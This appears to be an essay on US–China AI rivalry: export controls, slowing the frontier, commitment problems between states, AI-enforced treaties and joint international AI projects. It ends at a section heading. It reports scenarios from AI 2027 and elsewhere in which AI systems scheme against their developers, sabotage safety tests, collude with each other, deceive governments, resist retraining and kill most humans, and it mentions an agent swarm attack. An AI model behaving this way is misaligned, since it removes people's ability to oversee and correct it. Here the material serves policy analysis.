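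Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called his version an entente in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build up AI quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy, somewhat as President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme offered countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, and Amodei hoped that even they would eventually prefer the bargain to fighting a stronger opponent.

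Chinese leaders would see the two offers quite differently. Aschenbrenner's would leave the Chinese Communist Party in charge at home, while Amodei's coalition would exist partly to spread democracy. The party's core interest is to keep its power and legitimacy, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Its leaders may see little value in faster growth if they also expect to lose office.

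### What Amodei asks for now

Amodei has since changed his view of what a lead is for. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called for strict export controls on AI hardware. He argued that a few years without enough chips would hold autocracies back, and that democracies could use this buffer to build AI more carefully. Anthropic estimated the length of the buffer in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, writing that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they stopped chip smuggling and the copying of American models.

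By September, Amodei wanted the democracies to start using their lead to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He was persuaded by AI's growing part in building its own successors and by the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Companies could keep training models, but he wants them to take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators working inside the companies to confirm it.

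His plan has three steps. First, each company gives the evaluators access, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

Amodei wants Washington to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, stop smugglers, and keep Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wants to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. He says democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

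He is vaguer about what he wants from China. He has suggested a speed limit on AI that improves itself and compared it to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. He thinks such a limit is just barely possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still wanted coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls" and still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

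In 2024 the lead was supposed to determine who would set the terms, but in 2026 Amodei mostly wants to use it to gain time, which is a more modest goal. He now needs China's help to do this, even as he asks Washington to keep China behind. Chinese state media called the September essay a "Cold War playbook", as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

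Both the old plan and the new one assume that the leader can win a lead and keep it, turn it into bargaining power, persuade China to accept terms rather than act first, and then keep its own word. They also assume that the lead will be long enough for the leader to use some of it on safety. If any of these assumptions fails, the plan fails. The weakest seem to be that China will wait and that the leader can bind itself.

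### How long the lead is

In November 2026, Amodei estimated that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Scher and colleagues had earlier guessed about six months. These are judgements by people who follow the industry closely, and Amodei also sells American models and campaigns for export controls. The size of the lead also depends on what one compares. Chinese models are just as capable by some measures, according to KPBS, but comparisons of public models miss some of the best American ones, which companies keep to themselves.

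The American advantage in hardware looks bigger than the gap between the models. In November 2025 Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put American compute at ten times China's. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute would need about two years to match what the rival can train today. Amodei's figure for the gap between the models is at most half that. The calculation is crude because neither country puts all its chips into one training run, but it suggests that Chinese companies have ways to make up for their shortage of chips.

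Distillation is probably one way Chinese companies could narrow an American lead. Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of trying to copy Claude's abilities through 151 million interactions, as reported in Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless. Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, and they could steal a finished model. *Against racing to AGI* places AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five would be needed to keep out a determined and well-resourced state.

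Washington could close some of these routes, but doing so would risk Chinese retaliation. As NDTV explains, China can restrict exports of the rare earths used in missiles and drones, and American data centres depend on many Chinese components. The hardware advantage will shrink as China learns to make better chips. Tarun Chhabra, who runs national security policy at Anthropic, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he expected it to last "for the next several years" (*Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*).

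### What faster research does to a lead

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic from the inside and reported in November 2026 that AI's help with research was making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives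 superintelligence within a year. It is far from certain that the acceleration will compound, because a one-time doubling that then levels off would look much the same so far.

The length of a lead depends mainly on whether the rival also speeds up. If a leader nine months ahead doubles its pace while its rival continues as before, the leader will do two years' worth of work in the next year and the rival will do one. The gap will then be 21 months of work at the original pace.

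If the rival instead doubles its pace at the same moment, it is still nine months' worth of work behind, but it can now do that work in four and a half months. This could happen if the AI doing the research were on sale to everyone, or if the rival stole it. METR's measurement doesn't show whether Chinese companies have sped up too, since it covers only one American company. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models for safety reasons, which may also keep more of the speedup within the United States.

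### Turning the lead into terms

A country can lead in AI and still have little to bargain with. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances are left out of the analysis. He also asks why anyone should expect the United States to keep control of an AI powerful enough to make these other factors irrelevant.

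*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, suggests that a country's power over its rivals may depend more on the size of its lead in AI than on the level of capability it reaches. Advocates of racing tend to assume that reaching a certain level gives a country power over everyone below it. If the lead matters more, a country at level 30 on some scale of capability could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. It could then stay ahead for years without ever being able to dictate terms. The paper leaves open whether AI that improves its own algorithms might quickly produce a large enough lead.

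A smaller lead could still help in negotiations. The report *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on Noahpinion by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says that extending the American lead would buy time to manage the risks and increase American leverage. It also recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them.

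In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) look for leverage outside AI. They argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. They do not assume that a lead in AI is enough to make China agree. Threatening trade restrictions would give China a reason to restrict rare earth exports in return.

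### Why a generous promise may not be enough

Suppose the leader really does intend to be generous. China may still have a reason to act before the lead becomes decisive.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what could stop rational governments from reaching a settlement, given that war is costly and there is usually some division of the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting. Part of his answer was the commitment problem. If power is shifting quickly, the declining state may attack early because it cannot rely on the rising state's promises. This can happen even if the rising state is not aggressive, because nothing would stop it from changing its mind later.

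In an invented example, everything the two states are contending for is worth 100. If they fought today, the weaker state would win 40 on average and lose 15 in the fighting, for a net 25. The stronger would win 60 on average and also lose 15, for a net 45. Fighting would destroy 30, so any peaceful split that gives the weaker state between 25 and 55 leaves both better off. If the balance of power stayed as it is, they could settle on 40 for the weaker state and 60 for the stronger.

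Now suppose that the stronger state will have superintelligence next year and could then take everything with almost no losses. It promises to hand over 40 anyway. The weaker state would prefer 40 to the 25 it can get by fighting, but next year it will have no way to enforce the promise. If it expects to receive nothing, it does better by striking now. Both states are then worse off than under the promised split, since the stronger one gets 45 when it was willing to settle for 60.

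The weaker state should wait if the promised share, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, is more than 25, so it does not need to be certain that the leader will keep its word. The chance has to be above 62.5% for a promise of 40, and above about 31% for a promise of 80. But the more the leader promises, the more it gains by breaking the promise, so a very generous offer may be harder to believe.

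All this assumes that the weaker state would lose fairly little by striking. If it lost 45, say from nuclear retaliation, its net payoff would be minus five, and it would do better to wait even if it gained nothing. Fear of nuclear war therefore makes an all-out attack less likely, but it does less to prevent sabotage of the leader's project, which would bring the weaker state smaller losses.

### Three ways to make the promise believable

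One remedy is shared control. If both governments had to consent before either used the most powerful systems, the leader could not use them against its partner. But the leader would have to give up the freedom of action it raced for, and both governments would have to make sure that neither could build a second system in secret.

The leader could also offer hostages, meaning things it values that the other side could destroy or withhold if it broke its promise. In the example, the leader saves 40 by breaking a promise of 40, so the hostage has to be worth more than 40 to it. The hostage might be data centres that China could disable or supplies that only China can provide. But superintelligence might remove the threat by defending the data centres or finding a substitute for the supplies.

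The most direct remedy is to hand over part of the share in advance, in a form the weaker state can keep, such as chips or copies of the models. The table shows how much trust each arrangement then requires.

| Share the weaker state already holds securely | Further share promised | Chance of the promise being kept that makes waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | Above 62.5% |
| 0 | 80 | Above 31% |
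| 15 | 25 | Above 40% |
| 25 or more | Any | None needed |

In AI 2027 the two sides try something else, and have their AI systems negotiate and guarantee the bargain.

Export controls work against the last remedy because they reduce what China holds securely. If they succeed, they also make the shift in power larger and faster, which is the condition Fearon thought most dangerous. Washington may still have good reasons for them, since China can't easily win the race if it is short of chips. But the larger the lead Amodei wants, the more reassurance China would need to refrain from acting while the United States acquires it, and his essays offer China little beyond cooperation on safety.

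A defender of the plan could reply that superintelligence will make the world far richer. If there were 1,000 to divide rather than 100, the leader could hand over 40 and keep 96% of the total, so it would gain little by breaking the promise. This growth would help much more if the two governments mainly want wealth than if each mainly wants not to be at the other's mercy, because growth doesn't give them more security to divide. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference addresses this fear, but China would have to take it on trust, like the plan's other promises. It would also have to trust later presidents and whoever else controlled the AI by then.

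### Spending the lead on safety

Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to make the models safer. A lead of six to 12 months is too short for that. Qubit reports that he accepts that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. So either export controls have to extend the lead to the one or two years that Anthropic hopes for, or China has to slow down as well.

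The leading American laboratories share the national lead and are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that slows down alone may fall behind another. Amodei therefore wants the companies to coordinate, which according to Infobae would require an antitrust exemption from the government.

Anthropic's unilateral action has been modest. The company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in such a close race. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

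Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and would let a qualified agency extend the period. If each wait delayed progress by the full 60 to 90 days and China did not slow down, a lead of six to 12 months would cover two to six waits. The actual delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

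Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Anthropic presents the wait as an experiment and says it may extend the period.

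The legal version has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the agency that grants or refuses permission. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei says much about how to keep AI in line but nothing about how to keep the officials in line. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the whole approach of staying ahead to set a good example, because it also induces other companies to race to superintelligence.

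### The case against racing

The most direct criticism of the plan comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive lead, as the plan assumes, then racing to build it is dangerous for the country that starts the race. Rivals who understand the stakes have a reason to go to war before the system is built. Countries in the race cut corners and may lose control of what they build. Even if the United States wins and keeps control, whoever commands the system may have enough power to undermine American democracy.

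Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum extend this argument to other dangers, such as a gradual loss of human influence as people hand more decisions to machines. Solving the technical problem of alignment would directly address only the risk that a misaligned system takes over. Preventing a war or restraining a government takes laws, negotiations and institutions, and better AI does not speed these up very much.

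Haste also makes the technical problem harder. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use if nobody can stop development in response.

Advocates of speed reply that safety research needs advanced models to work on. Amodei partly agrees. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. But he thinks today's models provide plenty of material, so the need for advanced models is now a reason to slow down and study them. *Against racing to AGI* defines a racing state as one that avoids any limits on itself and tries to hold back its competitors. Amodei's position only partly fits this definition, because he now accepts limits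 on the United States but still wants to hold back its competitors.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the strategic disagreement as a game between two states, each of which can race or hold back. The table gives one state's payoffs, and only their order matters. The first two columns of numbers come from the paper, and the last is added to illustrate what would follow if winning alone were also worth less than advocates think.

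| Outcome for one state | As advocates of racing see it | After counting the dangers of haste | If winning alone is also worth less |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advocates see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Counting the dangers makes the result worse but doesn't change either state's choice, because racing still gives a payoff of 1 rather than 0 if the other state races, and 4 rather than 3 if it doesn't.

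In the last column, by contrast, a state that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, and should race only if it expects the rival to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence better. If they are right, two states that could check on each other would have no reason to cheat.

Whether they are right depends on the value of the prize for racing alone, which is their real disagreement with Aschenbrenner. A government confident that it can keep its lead and control its AI will value the prize at 4. One that expects sabotage, or fears losing control of the system, will value it lower. Nobody can measure this value, and the people making the decision are likely to be those most confident in the project.

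The case against racing is also harder to make if the rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether a state should race too in that case, though they note that human extinction might be considerably worse than a rival's victory. Their main response is that China's choice depends partly on what the United States does, and that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely.

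The Trump administration has tended to take the opposite view. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. The think tank advised American officials to ask China directly whether it would consider slowing down to deal with genuine security threats. It argues that such talks require both governments to see a danger to themselves, a less demanding condition than mutual trust. Before asking, Washington would need to decide how much of its lead it would give up, because if Goldstein and Salib are right, China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

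## Deals made by the AIs themselves in AI 2027

A future superpower's promise is hard to believe because its government could later change its mind. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical treaty that neither government could break, because the AI running on both countries' chips would exist to enforce it.

AI 2027 is a forecast written as a story about two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best AI, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down, and the story has an ending for each choice. In the "race" ending, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, while in the "slowdown" ending people stay in control. In both endings, the two countries' superintelligences negotiate a treaty.

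Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that 2027 was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but everyone on the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. In one later revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers.

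Lifland also said that he and his co-authors tried to get the main trends right and then filled in details that were individually unlikely. He recalled giving the particular goals they chose for the AIs perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The treaties depend on those goals, so they are more useful as worked examples than as predictions.

### A sham treaty in the race ending

In the race ending, OpenBrain continues at full speed. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4 rather than to follow the company's instructions. DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that American AI could topple his government, and he has also come to fear misalignment, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the President agrees.

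In 2028 the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two have different goals but agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 persuades American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs argue the same about the United States in Beijing. Both countries put AI in charge of a vast military buildup.

In 2029, the two countries agree to the AIs' proposal to end the buildup and use AI peacefully. Each will replace its AI with a common successor, Consensus-1. The two superintelligences design Consensus-1 and its chips together. They present Consensus-1 as an AI that wants America, China and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch the two countries replace their chips.

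The monitors can check which chips are in place but not what goals Consensus-1 has. It pursues a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs, which preferred sharing the future to fighting over it. Lifland calls this a "phantom deal". Both governments believe they have made peace, and for a while life improves enormously. People become more confident with each week that passes without a betrayal, although an AI waiting until it was sure of winning would behave the same way. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly all people with biological weapons to take the land they occupy.

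### Buying off the weaker AI

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain catches Agent-4 hiding its research, shuts it down, and trains less capable models that reason in plain English. Researchers read this reasoning to find out where training has gone wrong. By April 2028 they have Safer-4, a superintelligence that appears to do what they intended. The President has meanwhile merged the leading American projects, giving OpenBrain five times DeepCent's compute. DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned, but it cannot risk slowing down, so it tries a quick fix that doesn't work.

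The two governments try to reach an agreement themselves, and in December 2027 their diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator. Both countries have been developing ways to enforce such a deal, but they do nothing because neither wants to be seen giving in and neither is convinced that the technology would catch cheating.

At a summit the following June, the Americans warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned. They offer to prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Chinese suspect a ruse and refuse, but they agree to run tests designed by Safer-4, using older Chinese models. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests, and the talks get no further.

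In July, DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge. It admits, in a way it could later deny, that it does not care about China at all. It wants to accumulate power, compute and certain kinds of information, and to pursue research forever while spreading through space to gather resources. It asks what Safer-4 will offer in return for its cooperation.

Safer-4 offers DeepCent-2, rather than China, a minority share of the resources in space. The Americans give up little for now, because nobody is using those resources, and they avoid a war with an AI that is already part of China's armed forces. DeepCent-2 accepts the smaller share because its side is weaker. It has little interest in Earth, so it lets Safer-4 do nearly anything there. For a few percent more of space, it would even let the United States replace China's government with a puppet state.

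The AIs also draft a decoy treaty that appears to give both countries almost everything they want. The same mechanism enforces both the decoy and the secret bargain. Both countries will install chips that can run only Consensus-1, and Consensus-1 will prioritize enforcement over any later order or attempt to retrain it. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, so the American government knowingly takes part in the deception.

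Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, and the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections. Other countries join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is obviously under United States control.

### How an AI could bind two governments

In AI 2027, AIs negotiate the treaty's terms, look for violations and decide how to respond, which diplomats, inspectors and governments do in an ordinary arms treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues make a serious case for the mechanism in an appendix. They argue that if engineers can align a superintelligence with a company's instructions, they can align one with a treaty. The governments then need to confirm that both sides are really replacing their chips.

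The treaty would not depend on finding every chip. Once most of a country's chips ran the treaty's AI, a government that broke the treaty would have to fight that AI across much of its own infrastructure as well as its rival's. The AI would also search for hidden data centres. This would largely solve the commitment problem, because neither government would have enough independent power left to break its promise.

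Getting to that point is risky for the weaker side. Suppose American chips are worth 500 and Chinese chips 100, a ratio roughly equal to OpenBrain's advantage over DeepCent, and that military strength depends only on chips. The table shows what would happen if both countries replaced their chips at the same rate and the United States then broke the treaty.

| Share replaced in each country | Chips still obeying Washington | Chips opposing Washington |
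|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 100 |
| 20% | 400 | 200 |
| 40% | 300 | 300 |
| 60% | 200 | 400 |

Washington would have the advantage until both countries had replaced 40% of their chips. AI 2027 has them replace chips at the same pace and suggests starting with the most important ones, which would shorten this period but not eliminate it. It might be better for the United States to replace 40% of its chips before China replaced any. Washington would risk little by going first, since it would still have 500 to China's 100.

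Each government must also be able to verify for itself that the shared AI will enforce the treaty as signed, which is a harder requirement to meet. In the race ending, neither government can do this, and both are destroyed. In the slowdown ending, Washington has some reason for confidence but Beijing has none, and the AI that Beijing installs helps overthrow the Chinese government.

One side may know the truth and still be unable to convince the other. The American warning about DeepCent-2 was correct, but China couldn't distinguish it from a trick. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider whether AI-built lie detectors might have helped, but conclude that China would not have trusted American ones and that DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged Chinese ones.

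Even Washington is partly lucky, because AIs wrote most of the tests and arguments used to show that Safer-4 is safe. The human researchers know that if these are wrong, they will find out too late.

If both governments could check the shared AI's aims, such a treaty might hold better than any ordinary one. But they would first have to solve alignment for superintelligence, and each would need experts and equipment that no misaligned AI had compromised. The mechanism could therefore help the two countries divide control of the world after superintelligence is built, but it couldn't keep them safe during the race to build it.

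### Would the AIs make such a deal?

In a response to AI 2027, Gatlen doubts that the two AIs in the race ending could cooperate as described. The weaker AI would be in much the same position as the Chinese government, unable to tell whether its stronger partner was rigging the design of their successor. Merging their values might also take too long. Gatlen estimates, by intuition rather than calculation, about a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately.

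Merging values is less of a problem in the slowdown ending, where Consensus-1 mainly has to enforce a treaty, but verification is a problem in both endings. If DeepCent-2 could not check Safer-4's work, it might get none of the resources it was promised, so it would have good reason to fight or stall rather than make a deal.

Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery. Suppose open conflict has a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control. They could instead agree to delete one of the two at random, giving Agent-5 an 80% chance of surviving and DeepCent's AI a 20% chance, which would double the chances of each. But no stronger third party exists to make the loser submit to deletion. Consensus-1 would act as an enforcer, but the two AIs would have to trust each other's work while building it.

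Gatlen also finds it inconsistent that DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain while companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind disappear from the story. In the slowdown ending, the President merges the American projects, but Gatlen thinks the companies' political influence would make this difficult. If several companies had their own superintelligence, a deal between two AIs would not be enough.

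### Who ends up in charge

In the slowdown ending, an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, controls American superintelligence. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for any of them to plot against the rest. Enough of them want a fair election in 2028 that both parties get roughly equal help from the AI. This depends on the committee's choice, since voters have no way to insist on it.

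Kokotajlo and colleagues say this arrangement cannot last and that the committee will eventually have to give up its power or use AI to subvert democracy. They consider both plausible. Congress might be able to take control if the committee's members disagreed, but it could do little against a united committee with AIs working throughout the government, industry and the military. The scenario likens the committee to C. S. Lewis's "Conditioners", people with the power to shape all later generations as they please.

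The treaty might make this concentration of power harder to undo. Consensus-1 has to enforce the treaty's terms no matter what anyone later orders. A future Congress that learned of the secret division of space could not reverse it unless the AIs had included a way to amend the terms.

China's government accepts what looks like a generous peace and loses power about two years later, in a coup that AI 2027 presents as good news. A Chinese official who read the scenario would have a strong reason to reject any treaty that an AI had negotiated or would enforce.

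*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine articles, videos and discussions, mostly from the first few days after publication. Many commenters on the forum Zhihu complained of anti-China bias. Other coverage often left out or softened the espionage and the Chinese AI's betrayal, and one article that appeared on two mainstream news sites removed every mention of China from the timeline. The analysis suggests that most of this was probably self-censorship. The writers' caution suggests that it would be difficult to debate this kind of settlement openly in China, though blogs and forum posts don't show what the Chinese government thinks.

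Kokotajlo and colleagues do not endorse either ending. They think slowing down is better than racing, and they expect that most people in the slowdown ending would do much better than they had expected in 2025. But they disagree with many of the decisions in it and write, "It does not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for." The slowdown ending relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment and on good people winning power struggles. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something similar, and invite both companies to write their own scenarios.

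Lifland told Filan that the team had tried to write a happier ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months. They could not write one that seemed realistic, because it required the United States and China to accept a much longer slowdown. By July 2026 the group was nevertheless recommending such an agreement between the two countries, for a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

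## Building superintelligence in a joint international project

A joint project here means one that several governments fund and oversee together to develop advanced AI. It would combine American and Chinese work before either country had a superintelligence of its own. In AI 2027, by contrast, the two countries build rival superintelligences and then try to put them under common control.

The argument for a joint project is that states race because each fears what a rival would do with superintelligence. If both governments control the only project that can build it, neither has a reason to race the other. This works only if nobody can run a faster project outside it, since members would otherwise revive their own programmes to keep up. Members must also be unable to seize the result, or they will compete for control of the project instead.

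The most ambitious design, described in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), gives one body a monopoly on advanced AI development. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) makes a less demanding proposal. It urges both governments to back the world's best AI laboratory together, which would not by itself stop either from running others. The shared laboratory would have to stay well ahead of any national ones, because either country could use what it learned there to speed up its own AI development.

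A coalition could also leave China out at first and invite it later. The philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty for such a coalition in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes shared ownership of companies as an alternative to all of these arrangements in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025).

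| | MAGIC | Forethought's coalition | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States that join a ban on outside development | Nine founding states, with other states and large companies joining later | Investors from many countries |
| Control | Member states, under voting rules not yet written | Votes in proportion to equity, with 52% for the United States | Companies, within a framework set by government |
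| Benefits | Shared equitably among members | Profits in proportion to investment, with 10% of equity set aside for cooperative countries | Returns to shareholders |
| Security | One isolated site in a neutral country | Model weights split among the founders, and kill switches | Companies' own measures, under government rules |
| China | Could launch the project with the United States | Invited, but not as a founder | Its investors could buy shares, if governments let them |

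### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that checking a finished model is too late, because the model may become dangerous during training. They would allow training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP only inside the consortium. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs elsewhere, and would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out. This limit would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1 outside the consortium, since that took about four times as much compute. The limit would have to fall as algorithms improved.

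The consortium would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models, and if not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first benefits would be scientific discoveries such as new medicines, which are easy to share because passing them to one more country costs almost nothing. Dividing the income from general-purpose AI would be much harder, and Hausenloy and colleagues say little about it except that it should be equitable. They suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most secret research. Most members would then have to trust a laboratory they could not inspect.

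Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the proposal, returned to the idea twice. In *Taking control* (2023), he and Akash Wasil emphasise that a worldwide cap on compute would let the consortium work without rushing. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues, proposes that countries first adopt measures meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states, and finally develop the science needed to build powerful AI that people can control.

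In these plans, the race stops mainly because of the ban. The shared laboratory gives countries a reason to keep the ban, since they can still expect to benefit from advanced AI.

Proposals differ widely on where the monopoly should begin. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several. Bilge's treaty would reserve training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a joint laboratory and cap that laboratory's training at 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Forethought would start the monopoly at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, 10,000 times Bilge's lower limit. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, sorts AI by risk instead of compute. It would confine very high-risk AI to a joint laboratory and forbid extremely risky AI until adequate safeguards existed. Risk is closer than compute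 to what governments care about, but they would have to agree, before anyone trained a model, on how risky it would be.

### Why the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan

The United States has proposed an international monopoly of this kind to a rival before. In March 1946, the State Department's Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could do safer nuclear work under licence.

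The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each plant was secretly serving a weapons programme. If only an international authority could lawfully run such plants, any other plant would be a violation whatever its purpose. The same reasoning supports giving a joint project a monopoly on large training runs. A foreign intelligence service would no longer have to work out whether a huge data centre was training a chatbot or a system meant to achieve dominance, because both would break the rules.

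Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose as negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would discuss controls separately. Moscow objected to foreign officials inspecting and managing Soviet industry, and to losing its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would also have had to open its territory while the Americans still had bombs. In July, during the talks,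 the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific.

The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the main American principles that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never put them into effect. The Soviet Union, which had been working urgently on its own bomb since 1945, tested one in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any terms, but the failure does show that unfair steps toward a fair final arrangement can badly undermine it. The weaker state had to give up secrecy and its own programme first, while the stronger one would disarm last and still know how to make bombs. A joint AI project could repeat this mistake if China had to admit inspectors and stop large training runs while American companies kept their best models and most of the chips.

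But the Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence that no joint project could succeed. America already had the bomb in 1946, whereas nobody has superintelligence yet, so both countries could give up their separate efforts to build it at the same time. The Soviet Union could also expect to catch up and to be safe once it had. A Chinese government that feared a decisive American lead, or feared that either side would lose control of its system, would have less reason to prefer building superintelligence alone.

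### Intelsat, where the leader kept the largest say

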